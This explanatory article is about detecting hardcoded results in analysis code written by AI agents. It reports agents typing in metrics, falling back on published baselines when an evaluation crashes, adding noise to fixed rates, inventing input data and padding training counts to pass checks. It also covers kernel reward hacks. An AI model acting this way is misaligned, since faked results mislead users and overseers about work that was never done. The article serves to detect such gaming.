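# Detecting Hardcoded Results in AI-Generated Analysis Code

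## What counts as a hardcoded result

An AI agent is a language model that writes files, runs code and reports results over many steps with little supervision. Researchers now have agents carry out whole data analyses. The agent receives a dataset and a question, then writes a script, usually in Python or R, that should load the data and compute statistics from it. It runs the script and puts the numbers into a table or written report, which is all that most readers see.

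The agent typed some of the numbers in such reports directly into the script instead of calculating them from the data. The script then printed them next to the statistics it had calculated. Programmers call a value written directly in source code, such as 0.98, a literal, and they call it hardcoding to use a literal where the code should calculate the value. Since 2025, audits of agent-written research have found hardcoded numbers in machine learning, physics and social science.

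A reported number is a hardcoded result if the script's output or the report presents it as computed from the data, but no computation path leads to it from the data. A computation path is the chain of operations, in the code that ran, that connects the dataset to the number. The wording comes from *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, in which Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild the tables of 48 social-science papers from a description of the methods and the original data. They then searched the agents' scripts for literals that appeared as statistical results but had "no computation path from the dataset". In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same category in their auditing system and extend it to figures in an output template.

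In program analysis, a source is a place where data enter the program, such as the line that reads a data file, and a sink is a place where a value leaves it, such as a print statement. Following the path back through the code from a statistic at the sink leads to the source if the statistic was computed from the data, but to a literal if it was hardcoded.

### One regression, four scripts

Fitting a straight line by least squares to four points, with x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and y = 2, 3, 5, 6, gives a slope of 1.40. The squared vertical distances between the points and the line add up to 0.20, and the squared distances between the y values and their mean add up to 10. R-squared, the share of the variation in y that the line accounts for, is therefore 1 − 0.20/10 = 0.98. The standard error of the slope, which measures its uncertainty, is 0.14.

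Version A of the script computes all three.

```python
# Version A
import numpy as np

x, y = np.loadtxt("data.csv", delimiter=",", unpack=True)  # source
n = len(x)
sxx = ((x - x.mean())**2).sum()
slope = ((x - x.mean()) * (y - y.mean())).sum() / sxx
fit = y.mean() + slope * (x - x.mean())
sse = ((y - fit)**2).sum()
se = np.sqrt(sse / (n - 2) / sxx)
r2 = 1 - sse / ((y - y.mean())**2).sum()
print(f"slope {slope:.2f}  se {se:.2f}  R2 {r2:.2f}")      # sink
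```

The other versions keep every line of A except the one that sets `r2`.

```python
# Version B
r2 = 0.98

# Version C
try:
    from sklearn.metrics import r2_score
    r2 = r2_score(y, fit)
except Exception:
    r2 = 0.98

# Version D
r2 = np.random.normal(0.98, 0.005)
```

Version B prints the same results as version A: slope 1.40, standard error 0.14, R-squared 0.98. B computes the slope and standard error from the data, but its R-squared is a hardcoded result, even though the value is correct. A hardcoded number doesn't have to be false, and an agent that has seen the right answer somewhere will often type it in. But B would print an R-squared of 0.98 for any other dataset too, so that value is not evidence about this one.

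Version C computes R-squared with the scikit-learn library and falls back on the literal if anything goes wrong. On a machine with scikit-learn installed, C computes 0.98 from the four points, and the output is a real result. On a machine without it, the import fails, the `except` branch runs, and the same 0.98 is hardcoded. The definition therefore applies to a number from a particular run, since the same script can produce either kind.

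Version D draws R-squared from a random generator centred on 0.98. It prints 0.98 in about two-thirds of runs and nearly always 0.97 or 0.99 in the rest. None of this variation comes from the data, although it looks like the ordinary variation of a real experiment.

### Constants that belong in the code

Analysis scripts contain many literals, and nearly all of them are harmless. Version A contains the 2 in `n - 2`, which is part of the formula for the standard error. Other scripts contain a significance threshold of 0.05, a random seed of 42, or a factor of 1,000 to convert kilograms to grams. These numbers are inputs to a calculation or control how it runs. Nobody presents them as findings, so they don't meet the first condition.

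Published parameters are harder to classify because they can look just like results. The classification depends on how the report labels them, since inspecting the digits can't distinguish the two. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) gives agents 48 tasks, each of which is to improve on the published score of a machine-learning paper. One of those papers reached a mean absolute error of 0.065 in predicting a property of molecules. A script may legitimately print 0.065 in a column headed "published baseline", but if it prints 0.065 as the error of the agent's own new model without having evaluated that model, it contains a hardcoded result.

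A hardcoded setting is not a result, but it can also contradict the report. If the text describes a search for the best learning rate and the code fixes it at 0.001, the report is wrong about the method. Shen and colleagues classify this separately, as fabricated hyperparameters.

### What it looks like in real scripts

Bare assignments like the one in version B occur in practice. *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, audited AI-written papers and found one that claimed a 15–30% improvement in F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) on real datasets. That paper's repository contained no such comparison. The scores were typed into a list, starting with 0.85 for the new method.

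A hardcoded value does not have to look like a finding. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a study of how to evaluate agents, describes an agent that was supposed to calculate Chern numbers, integers that physicists use to classify certain materials, but returned a matrix of zeros. In another example, an agent replaced several key parameters with constants, so the calculation still ran but no longer depended on the inputs it should have used.

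Version C is almost identical to an example quoted by Moukpe and colleagues, in which an `except` block returns an error of 0.065, the published baseline, whenever the real evaluation crashes. They also found a similar case that doesn't involve a crash. An agent wrote `max(batches_seen, 55)` to satisfy a check on how much training had taken place. The computed count still reaches the output if it is 55 or more, but the literal replaces any lower count, so the script reports 55 after only 3 batches.

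The closest case to version D also comes from Chen and colleagues. A paper reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5%, defined as the share of episodes in which the system reached its goal within a step limit. The evaluation script added random noise to a fixed base rate of 0.85. Without the noise, the result would have been the same in every run, and a results table without a ± looks odd.

Sometimes a formula stands between the literal and the result. Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *PRBench*, asked agents to reproduce the computations of 30 physics papers. On one task an agent wrote most of a simulation of a quantum system, and then produced the figures from exponential decay curves with typed-in decay constants. The script did calculate every point it plotted, but the simulation supplied none of them. (In work like this there may be no dataset to load. The output of the simulation plays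 that part, and the path has to start there.)

An agent can also skip the script and write a number directly into the report, in which case the number has no path from the data either. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which has agents audit published empirical studies, requires an audited script to generate every numeric claim in the report. A number that the agent supplies itself fails the check.

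### Problems that resemble hardcoding

An agent can invent the input data and then analyse them properly. In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) gave agents a file of sensor readings that had nine column names but no rows. One model reported loading 2,400 rows, gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3 °C, and produced a maintenance schedule for nonexistent machines. Similarly, if an agent with an empty file made up four points and ran version A on them, the R-squared would be meaningless even though every line of the script was sound.

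Read strictly, the two conditions also cover invented data, since the result is not computed from the real dataset. Invented data still needs a separate name because the literal values replace the observations rather than the statistic, and the script then computes the statistic from them correctly. An auditor who looks only at the last few lines of the script will catch a hardcoded statistic but miss invented data.

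Invented data can have the same effect as version D. In a run that Moukpe and colleagues describe, an agent drew its target values at random around 0.065, the score it had to beat, with a spread of 0.02. It then fitted a model to them and reported an error of 0.0264. The script did compute that error, but with such a small spread, guessing the average every time gives an error of about 0.016. The choice of spread had therefore almost guaranteed that the agent would beat the score.

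Disclosure also matters. An agent that writes "the file was empty, so these figures come from simulated readings" may have produced useless figures, but it hasn't presented them as computed from the data. All seven models that Yang and colleagues tested made up data when the real data were missing, but they differed in whether they admitted it.

Computing the wrong quantity from the data is a different error from hardcoding. Suppose a script reports the correlation coefficient of the four points, 0.99, under the label R-squared. The number is wrong, but the script did compute it from the data. Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, recount a test in which an agent calculated the water balance of large river basins without weighting grid cells by how much of each is land. The values came within a few per cent of the reference, and no error message appeared. Kohler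 and colleagues report an agent that took party code 100 to mean Democrats in a dataset that coded them as 200. Mistakes like these can do as much damage as a typed-in number. But a check for results with no path from the data will pass them, and it should, because finding them takes someone who knows the right method.

A misattributed number came from an actual run, but the report assigns it to the wrong experiment, metric or run. If the agent first fitted its line to an earlier draft of the data file and got an R-squared of 0.91, and the report then gives 0.91 for the four points above, a script did compute that number, but from different data. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Beyond fabrication* and found that misattribution was the more common fault in the benchmark they studied.

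Detecting a hardcoded result requires the number's provenance, the record of which data, code and run produced it. This record is often missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, found that 83% of them release their code but only 38% release random seeds and execution traces. An outsider who has only the code can see how a number might have been produced but can't confirm that it was produced that way.

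The literature does not consistently distinguish these problems, and papers use the word "fabrication" differently. Alfaqeeh and colleagues use it for a number that no run ever produced. Chen and colleagues use it for any mismatch between a paper and its code or results, and their category of "experiment fabrication" includes both hardcoded metrics and ordinary mistakes in a formula. A published fabrication rate is therefore not the same as a hardcoding rate, and may be several times higher.

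### How the literal gets there

Agents seldom start by hardcoding the answer. In several of their physics tasks, Qiu and colleagues saw agents first write plausible simulation code. When the code crashed, failed to converge or ran too slowly, the agents wrote the required output files from hardcoded values or fitted curves instead of finding the cause, even though the instructions explicitly forbade hardcoded outputs. Qiu and colleagues suspect that agents become less likely to follow the ban over a long session, as debugging moves them further from the original instructions.

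An agent may hardcode a result because a file is missing, a software package is broken, or a method is too hard for it. Chen and colleagues, for example, describe agents that typed in a metric's value because the metric was too complicated to implement. Programmers routinely put a dummy value in an unfinished script so that the rest of it will run, and agents do this too. If the agent never replaces `r2 = 0.98`, the dummy value ends up in the report.

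An agent may also hardcode a result because it has seen the published answer. In early versions of their experiment, Kohler and colleagues let the agents see the published results, and the agents often copied them. In the final version, they blanked out every number in the tables before an agent started. Version B is what one would expect from an agent that had read "R² = 0.98" in a paper and needed a value for the cell.

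The definition does not depend on the agent's intent. The line `r2 = 0.98` misleads the reader of the report to the same degree whether the agent meant to deceive, forgot a placeholder, or lost track of its instructions. Shen and colleagues apply their categories whether or not the agent acted intentionally. Similarly, when a model cheats on an evaluation, NIST, the US standards agency, does not try to work out whether it understood that it was breaking the rules, because the cheating spoils the measurement either way. Motive matters for deciding what to do about an agent, but a script is poor evidence of it.

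## What a check of the final output can and cannot show

An output check examines only the final numbers or the report, not the code. Suppose a script P takes a dataset D and returns the results P(D). An output check applies a rule to P(D), and may also use a known answer or the sample size. Now suppose a second script, Q, ignores its input and always returns the constant c. If c = P(D), the two scripts return the same results on D, so any output check must accept both or reject both. To tell them apart, a reviewer needs the code itself, a record of the run, or a rerun on altered data, where P's results generally change but Q still returns c.

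Versions A and B of the regression script print the same three numbers, so an output check that passes A also passes B. Reviewers who read only the finished paper cannot tell the two versions apart either, and neither can anyone who grades a replication by whether its numbers match the original.

The argument holds only if the constant is right. If version B had contained 0.89, a checker who knew the true value could have rejected it. But the checker would have learned only that the number was wrong, since an honest mistake in the formula could also have produced 0.89.

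### Matching a known answer

Many benchmarks for AI agents use answer matching, in which the grader already has the correct value and accepts any answer close enough to it. *DSAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on data-science tasks, gives a typical example. When the task is to compute a correlation, the grading program checks that the output file exists, loads the coefficient, and accepts it if it is within 0.01 of the expected value.

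The check needs some tolerance because rounding and differences between software libraries change the last digits of correctly computed results. But any tolerance also lets through wrong numbers that are close to the true value. With a tolerance of 0.01 around the true R-squared of 0.98, version B passes with no error. Version D, which draws its value from a random generator, passes in about 95% of runs. The correlation coefficient mislabelled as R-squared also passes, since its unrounded value is 0.98995.

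Comparing the final output with reference values can also reject correct work. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), agents converted neuroscience datasets to a standard format, and graders checked summary counts of subjects, trials and neurons against reference values. This caught agents that had missed part of a dataset or filtered out the wrong neurons. It could also exclude correct solutions when a task had several valid ones, so the researchers also manually reviewed each agent's processing steps.

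### How often a matching answer came from the right analysis

The survey *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026) warns that a correct final answer does not always mean the agent performed the intended analysis. *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation* (Wu, Wang and Fan, 2026) measured how often it does. In each of its 2,000 benchmark tasks, a language model must write a program for pandapower, an open-source Python library that simulates electricity grids. One task is to change a transformer setting and disconnect a line in a model of the Illinois grid, run the simulation, and report the lowest voltage. A verified reference program gives the answer, 0.9861 of the nominal voltage. Whole numbers and true-or-false answers must match the reference exactly, while decimals have a relative tolerance of 1% and an absolute tolerance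 of 0.001.

A 1% tolerance is loose for voltages. Another task, on a different grid with different changes, has the answer 0.9820. It differs from this task's answer by only about 0.4%, so each answer would pass for the other task.

Wu and colleagues sampled 610 outputs that had passed the matching test and reran the programs behind them. Five automatic checks flagged 332 for review, and two practising power-systems engineers independently judged each of those. The team also examined the other 278. They then tried to overturn every ruling that a program had done the wrong analysis, so any bias in the audit would be towards undercounting such programs.

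Of the 610 outputs, 400 came from the configuration that Wu and colleagues recommend for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They weighted these 400 to represent all the accepted outputs and estimated that 81.5% had performed the requested analysis, while nearly one in five had reached the expected number some other way. The share that reached it some other way was about 45% for the smallest model and 15% for the group of largest models.

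The researchers also compared two ways of assisting the models. The full workflow put relevant library documentation into the prompt and offered targeted repairs when a program failed, while the baseline only returned error messages. In 170 cases, the same model produced a matching number for the same task under both workflows, so a grader checking only the numbers would have scored the workflows as equal. But the program had done the requested analysis in 87.6% of those cases under the full workflow and 65.9% under the baseline.

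The faulty programs had loaded the wrong grid, skipped a requested change, or taken the result from the wrong column. In one case, the task called for a DC power flow, a simplified version of the AC calculation. The program called the standard solver with the option `method='dc'`, but the library silently ignored the option and ran the full AC calculation. Under the audit's rules, this is the wrong analysis even if the answer falls within the tolerance.

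The audit's rules list hardcoded outputs as one kind of failure, alongside using the wrong solver, omitting changes and making unit errors that cancel out. The remaining 18.5% is therefore not a hardcoding rate, and Wu and colleagues attribute those errors to wrong networks, solvers, indices and table columns. The models also had little opportunity to hardcode the right answer, because neither the task nor the repair prompt contained it. An agent reproducing a published paper, though, may well have access to the answer.

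The five automatic checks compare each rerun program with the reference program or with physical limits:

| Check | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Network state | Whether the program loaded the right grid and made the requested changes |
| Solver | Whether it ran the required type of calculation, and whether that calculation converged |
| Physical sanity | Whether generation, demand and losses balance, and voltages stay between 0.5 and 1.5 times nominal |
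| Result extraction | Whether the printed expression picks out the same quantity as the reference program |
| Output provenance | Whether the correct answer appears as a literal with no solver call before it, and whether the printed number changes when the grid does |

These checks need the program and a working copy of the simulator, so they are not output checks. Only the provenance check is aimed at hardcoding, and it combines a search of the source code with a perturbation test.

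The audit set aside 38 outputs because their tasks were ambiguous or faulty. The other 572 included 143 that came from the wrong analysis. Together, the five checks flagged 129 of these (90.2%), but they also flagged 170 of the 429 outputs from sound programs (39.6%), so only 43.1% of the flagged outputs were actually wrong. Wu and colleagues recommend using the checks to decide what an expert should look at first, not to approve or reject programs. These rates cover all wrong analyses, so they don't show how well the provenance check finds typed-in answers.

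When the team rescored the recommended configuration's results with tolerances ten times tighter, about 40% of the matches from wrong analyses failed, compared with fewer than 2% of those from sound analyses. This lowered the estimated share of wrong analyses among accepted outputs from 18.5% to 12.0%. A tighter tolerance helps reject programs that land near the answer by luck, but it can't catch a script that contains the exact answer, because that script passes even at a tolerance of zero.

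Rejections were more reliable than acceptances. In a separate sample of 100 programs that ran but failed to match, 89 contained real errors, eight only presented the result badly, and three had ambiguous tasks.

### Checking reported numbers against each other

Original research has no known correct answer to check the output against, but a checker can test whether the reported statistics are consistent with one another. In a regression with one predictor, dividing the slope by its standard error gives a test statistic, t, and R-squared must equal t²/(t² + n − 2), where n is the number of points. The line that versions A and B print gives t = 1.40/0.14 = 10, so R-squared should be 100/102, or 0.98. Version B contains 0.98 and passes, but if it had contained 0.95, this calculation would have exposed it without the code or the data.

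The R package statcheck automates this kind of test for p-values. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) describe how it works in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*. It converts an article to plain text and searches for results in American Psychological Association format, such as "t(37) = −4.93, p < .001". The number in brackets is the degrees of freedom, which depends on the sample size. The degrees of freedom and the test statistic together determine the p-value, so statcheck recalculates it and compares it with the reported one. For the slope in the running example, the correct report is t(2) = 9.90, p = .010. If an agent typed p = .001, statcheck would mark an inconsistency. If it typed p = .06, statcheck would mark a gross inconsistency, because the error moves the result across the usual .05 significance threshold.

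Statcheck allows for rounding. A report of "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05" looks wrong, since a t of exactly 2.0 gives p = .055. But the 2.0 could be rounded from 2.05, which gives p = .0498, so statcheck does not flag it.

Inconsistencies are common in papers written by people. Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from eight psychology journals. About half of the papers that used significance tests had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had a gross inconsistency. At these rates, a single mismatch in an agent's report is weak evidence of hardcoding. It also doesn't show which of the p-value, the test statistic or the degrees of freedom is wrong.

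Researchers dispute how many errors statcheck finds. Nuijten (2018), in *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics*, puts its overall accuracy at 96.2% to 99.9%. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell*, cites a reanalysis of the Nuijten group's evaluation results in which its sensitivity, the share of real inconsistencies it flags, was only 52%. Because most reported results are consistent, a program can miss half of the inconsistent ones and still classify nearly all results correctly.

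Statcheck can also miss results because of how they are formatted. It found 67.5% of the results that a manual search found in 49 articles. It missed most of the others because they were in tables or had an effect size between the test statistic and the p-value. It would therefore miss most regression results that an agent puts in a table.

A script with a hardcoded result can easily pass the test even if extraction is perfect. It can set `t = 9.90` as a literal and then call a statistics library to compute the p-value from it. The two numbers will always agree, although neither was computed from the data.

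### Means that cannot occur

The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) checks whether a reported mean is possible for whole-number data. If 20 people answer a survey question with whole numbers from 1 to 7, their answers add up to a whole number, so the mean must be a multiple of 1/20, or 0.05. A reported mean of 3.48 is impossible because it would need a total of 69.6. A mean of 3.45 passes because it equals 69/20, whether the script averaged 20 answers or contains the line `mean = 3.45`.

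GRIM works best on small samples. With 20 responses, only 20 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur, so a mean typed in at random has an 80% chance of failing. With 90 responses the chance drops to 10%, and with 100 or more every two-decimal mean is possible. The test therefore could not have caught the agent described earlier that invented 2,400 rows of sensor readings.

A computed mean can fail GRIM too. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, the script might correctly calculate 66/19 = 3.47, which fails if the report still gives the sample size as 20.

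Crone and Green (2025), in *Tools of the data detective*, review GRIM and related methods. GRIMMER extends GRIM to standard deviations. SPRITE constructs datasets that would produce the reported statistics, so readers can judge whether they look realistic. When its creators applied it to a study of how many carrots young children ate, the reconstruction implied that some had eaten at least 46. Crone and Green stress that such an anomaly is not enough to establish misconduct.

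Another method in their review looks for standard deviations that are too similar, since sampling alone should make them vary. A table might fail that test if an agent typed almost the same ± value into every row. It would probably pass if the agent drew random scores, as version D does, and computed their standard deviations, because these would vary as expected from sampling.

### Digit frequencies

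Digit tests usually rely on Benford's law. In many large collections of numbers, the first digit is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and under 5% start with 9. People who invent numbers may spread the first digits too evenly, and a statistical test can detect the difference.

A Benford's Law test needs far more numbers than most analyses report; Version A, for example, prints only three. Eckhartt and Ruxton (2023), in *Investigating and preventing scientific misconduct using Benford's Law*, give a rule of thumb of at least 200, though they think some testing may be worthwhile with as few as 20. Crone and Green put the minimum at 250. The number needed also depends on how the data deviate from the law. In simulations, *Assessing Conformance with Benford's Law* found that the tests easily detected evenly spread digits. For one skewed distribution,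 however, they had little power even with 1,000 numbers, and some became effective only at 10,000. Above about 3,000 numbers, the tests also start to reject data for trivial deviations.

A Benford's law test also needs numbers that span several orders of magnitude, such as river lengths or city populations. R-squared and accuracy scores lie between 0 and 1, and the scores in a results table often bunch together. In a column of genuine accuracies between 0.81 and 0.89, every first digit is 8.

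Digit tests have almost no value for individual hardcoded statistics and are better suited to raw data. Eckhartt and Ruxton applied them to measurements of animal behaviour from two retracted papers and three papers under no suspicion. Their recommended test found significant deviations in both retracted datasets and in none of the others. The test might help expose an agent that invented its input data, but only if real data of that type follow Benford's law. Normally distributed measurements don't, so the test can't detect an agent that fills a column of human heights from a random generator.

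### What output checks do well

Output checks take little effort and don't require the code. Nuijten and colleagues could screen 30,717 articles because statcheck needed only the text. For most of those articles, tracing the results through the original scripts would have been impossible. Routine use of statcheck also seems to change what authors submit. In *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline*, Nuijten and Wicherts compared two psychology journals that adopted statcheck in peer review with two similar journals that did not. Across more than 7,000 articles, adoption was associated with a steep fall in inconsistent p-values.

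Output checks are most reliable when a value is impossible. If the inputs to GRIM are right, a mean of 3.48 from 20 whole-number answers is wrong no matter how the script was written. The same is true of a negative standard error, or an R-squared of 1.03 from the four-point regression. A reader can reject these values from the report, without seeing the agent's code.

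## Scanning the source code for typed-in numbers

Versions A and B of the regression script print the same line, but a reader can tell them apart by their code, because B contains `r2 = 0.98`. A literal scan automates the search for such lines. It takes the script and a list of the reported numbers and returns every place where one of those numbers appears as a literal in the code. The scan never runs the script, so it doesn't need the data or a working copy of the software.

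### The algorithm

A parser first turns the script into a syntax tree, a nested structure that breaks each statement into its grammatical parts. For `r2 = 0.98`, the tree has an assignment with two branches, the name `r2` and the constant 0.98. The `ast` module in Python's standard library does this.

The scan then walks the tree and collects every numeric literal with its line number and role, which it determines from the surrounding nodes. The 0 in `x[0]` is an index, the 42 in `seed(42)` is a random seed, the 8 and 6 in `figsize=(8, 6)` set the size of a plot, and the 0.05 in `if p < 0.05` is a threshold. The scan discards literals in these roles because they rarely hold results.

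The scan rounds each remaining literal to the precision of each reported number and checks whether the two match. For example, a literal of 0.9804 matches a reported 0.98.

```
scan(script, reported):
    matches = []
    for each numeric literal v in parse(script):
        role = role of v, from the nodes around it
        if role is index, seed, plot size or threshold:
            skip v
        for each r in reported:
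            if v, rounded to the decimals of r, equals r:
                add (rank[role], line of v, v, r) to matches
    return matches, sorted by rank
```

A sensible order for review starts with literals typed directly into a print or write call, because no other code can change them before they are output. Assignments to a result variable and entries in a results dictionary come next, because a later line could overwrite them. Literals in error handlers follow, since the handler may never run, and everything else goes last.

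The scan can identify result variables from a list of typical names, such as `r2`, `accuracy` and `p_value`, or by checking which names appear in the print statement. If the value passes through other variables before reaching the print statement, the scan would have to trace how the statements depend on one another.

Two Python quirks can also cause errors in a simple scanner. Python's syntax tree stores −0.98 as a minus sign applied to 0.98, so the scanner has to recombine them. Python also treats `True` as an integer equal to 1, so the scanner would list the `unpack=True` in version A as a number unless it excludes `True`.

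### Running it on versions A to D

The reported numbers are 1.40, 0.14 and 0.98.

| Version | Numeric literals | Match | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 (four times), 1 | None | – |
| B | 2 (three times), 0.98 | 0.98 | Assignment to `r2` |
| C | 2 (three times), 0.98 | 0.98 | Assignment to `r2` in an error handler |
| D | 2 (three times), 0.98, 0.005 | 0.98, in about two-thirds of runs | Argument of a random generator |

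The scan passes A and flags B, which no output check could do. It also flags C, but it doesn't show whether the handler ran. The flag is a false alarm if scikit-learn is installed.

The scan misses D whenever the random draw rounds to 0.97 or 0.99, because the script then contains no literal equal to the reported number. If the script printed four decimals, the draw would round to 0.9800 in fewer than 1% of runs, so the scan would almost always miss D.

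A separate rule can catch D by looking for the random generator instead of the number. Kuznetsov and colleagues added such a rule after agents' downloads failed and the agents put random numbers in variables named like model output. Their static checker now stops the run when it finds this pattern, and it has done so in practice. The rule needs exceptions because many sound analyses use random numbers. *VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026), a system of agents that tests hypotheses on medical images, scans for code that generates mock or random data in place of real measurements. It counts bootstrap resampling and random jitter in plots only as warnings.

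### Chance matches

Some matches are coincidences. Suppose ten distinct two-decimal literals between 0 and 1 remain after the scan has discarded those with harmless roles. If a computed result is equally likely to be any of the 100 two-decimal values from 0.00 to 0.99, it matches one of the ten literals 10% of the time. With four decimals, there are 10,000 possible values, and each literal still matches only one of them (0.98 matches 0.9800), so the chance of a match falls to 0.1%. In general, k distinct literals with at most d decimals match a random d-decimal result with probability k/10^d.

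These chances add up over a whole report. Twenty independent two-decimal results produce two chance matches on average, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. With four decimals, the probability of at least one match is 2%.

Real results aren't spread evenly, which can make chance matches more likely. Many accuracy scores lie between 0.80 and 0.99, and so do common settings such as a training share of 0.80 or a confidence level of 0.95. If four of the ten literals fall in that range and the result is equally likely to be any of the 20 two-decimal values in it, the chance of a match is 20%.

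Extra decimals also help because a typed-in 0.98 printed to four decimals ends in two zeros, which happens by chance in only one computed result in 100. The four-point regression is one of those results, since its R-squared is exactly 0.98 and version A would also print 0.9800.

A false alarm can also come from a literal that matches the report exactly for a legitimate reason, such as a published baseline that the script prints for comparison. A person or a model has to read the surrounding code to recognize this. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes that step in a similar scan for coding benchmarks. Its auditing agent extracts the literals from another agent's code change, finds those that also occur in the benchmark's tests, and judges each overlap individually. The agent is instructed to treat a shared 0 as usually harmless and a shared checksum or exact expected output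 as suspicious. If it can't write a test that demonstrates the problem, the finding is downgraded to a note.

### Text search or syntax tree

A plain text search for `0.98` takes one command and finds the literal in versions B, C and D. It also finds 0.985, 10.98 and the comment `# paper reports 0.98`. It misses `.98` and `9.8e-1`, which a parser reads as the same number. Searching for any run of digits is worse, because only five of the 11 matches in version A are numeric literals. The other six are in the variable name `r2`, the label `R2` and the format code `.2f`.

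Text search is better for finding numbers inside strings. A scan that collects only numeric literals misses the 0.98 in `print("R2 0.98")`. Text search also works on configuration files and on scripts with syntax errors. A thorough scanner would use the syntax tree for the code, then search the strings and accompanying files as text.

Text matches can be hard to interpret. In the work on VERITAS, Stoffl and colleagues used regular expressions (text-search patterns) to search the agents' statistics code for what they call literal p-value assignment, and they report rates from 0.7% to 17.2% depending on the system. They define this as a hardcoded significance threshold of 0.05, which is normal in an analysis. But when they discuss the results, they describe models typing in p-values instead of computing them, which would be hardcoding results. The line `p = 0.05` could be either, so these rates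 can't be read as hardcoding rates. A syntax tree would distinguish `p < 0.05` from `p = 0.05`, but it wouldn't show whether the agent meant the second as a threshold or a result.

### Numbers the scan misses

An agent can put 0.98 in a configuration file and write `r2 = config["r2"]`, or save it in a table that the script later loads. The script then contains no matching literal, and loading the table looks like loading data. To find the number, the scanner has to search the script and every other file the agent created.

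A script can also build the number from parts, as in `r2 = 98 / 100` or `r2 = 1 - 0.02`. A scanner can catch both by evaluating any expression that contains only literals. To catch `a = 98` followed by `r2 = a / 100`, it also has to track the value of `a` across lines.

Rounding also causes misses. A script might set `r2 = 0.9746` and print 0.975, which the agent then rounds to 0.98 in the report. The scan rounds 0.9746 to 0.97 and finds no match. If the report gives a percentage, the scan also has to try multiplying each literal by 100.

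In *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, Adikari and Herath (2026) ran a more capable scanner on AI-written code. They asked three inexpensive models for Java solutions to 992 problems from Project Euler, a public set of mathematical puzzles with numeric answers, and told the models not to type in known answers. Every solution had to pass its answer to a function called `setAnswer`, so the scanner could start from the expression passed to that function. It then carried constants forward through assignments to check whether the value was ultimately a literal.

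The scanner classified 2,913 of 7,593 solutions (38.4%) as making no attempt to compute the answer. Another 246 contained real computation but returned a literal anyway. Adikari and Herath could compare 1,843 of the literals with published answers, and only 92 were correct. A scan for only the known correct answers would have missed 95% of these literals, which is a good reason to compare literals with the numbers the agent reported.

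In one configuration, 792 solutions computed an answer by multiplying the problem's number by 97, adding 13 and scrambling the result, without using anything from the problem itself. None of these answers appeared in the code as a literal. The only two signs the researchers found were that all 792 answers were wrong and that the solutions ran about a thousand times faster than a real attempt. The scanner seems to have classified these solutions as never setting an answer, although each returned one when run.

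An equivalent line in the regression script would be `r2 = 0.9 + n / 50`. With four points it gives 0.98, but neither of its literals, 0.9 and 50, matches a number in the report.

### What existing linters look for

A linter checks source code for likely mistakes and poor style without running it. Several linters have a rule against "magic numbers", constants that appear in the code without explanation, but this rule doesn't catch version B.

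Pylint's *magic-value-comparison / R2004* flags constants only in comparisons, such as `measurement > 100`. Users must load a plugin to enable it, and by default it exempts 0, 1 and −1. The recommended fix is to give the number a name, as in `THRESHOLD_VAL = 100`, but Version B's `r2 = 0.98` already has that form. Astral's *magic-value-comparison (PLR2004)*, which is derived from Pylint's rule, also covers only comparisons. Palantir's *Rule: no-magic-numbers*, written for TypeScript, looks beyond comparisons but exempts variable assignments such as Version B's. These rules are meant to make code easier to read, so they don't check whether a named constant is a fabricated result.

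Scientific linters look for different problems. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) uses a small language model to check Python code against 66 patterns, including missing random seeds and data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model being trained. Samsonau describes no pattern for typed-in results. The leakage pattern even lists statistics loaded from constants as "NOT a bug", which is reasonable for leakage because a constant can't pick up information from the test set during the run. On human-labelled notebooks, the tool found every case of leakage in data preparation, and 65% of its flags were correct. This evaluation did not measure how well it finds hardcoded numbers.

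*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) comes closer with a scanner for code that hides its own failures. One of its 15 checks looks for error handlers that swallow exceptions, so it should flag version C whatever number the handler contains. Parris found 0.435 serious problems per file in 955 files attributed to AI, and 0.242 per file in 955 written by people. But the check closest to hardcoding, for whether outputs have a traceable origin, is one of two that the scanner leaves to human reviewers.

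### Looking for a computation that should be there

The opposite scan checks whether the script contains a computation that it should. Suppose the rule for the regression script requires a call to scikit-learn's `r2_score`. Versions B and D fail, as they should. Version C passes, even on a machine where the import fails and the script prints the typed-in number. Version A fails, although its R-squared is real, because it uses the formula directly. To avoid that false alarm, the rule would have to recognise every acceptable way to compute R-squared.

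A script can also easily satisfy the rule by calling `r2_score(y, fit)`, ignoring the result and then setting `r2 = 0.98`.

Researchers who train models to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, have faced similar tricks. A model can earn its reward by calling a ready-made operation from the PyTorch library instead of writing a kernel. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a check that uses the syntax tree to find the kernels, then starts at the program's entry point and follows every name it encounters to its definition. If this search reaches no kernel, the reward is zero, so defining a kernel without using it doesn't help.

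*Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) uses a stricter check that also rejects programs that call a kernel but do part of the heavy computation in PyTorch, and programs whose kernels only copy their input to their output. Such rules are practical because a kernel has a recognisable form and the list of permitted PyTorch functions is short. Data analysis allows many more ways to do the same calculation.

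A reviewer can also combine the two kinds of scan, since a literal that matches a number in the report is more suspicious when the script never performs the calculation that should have produced it.

### ABE-Ralph

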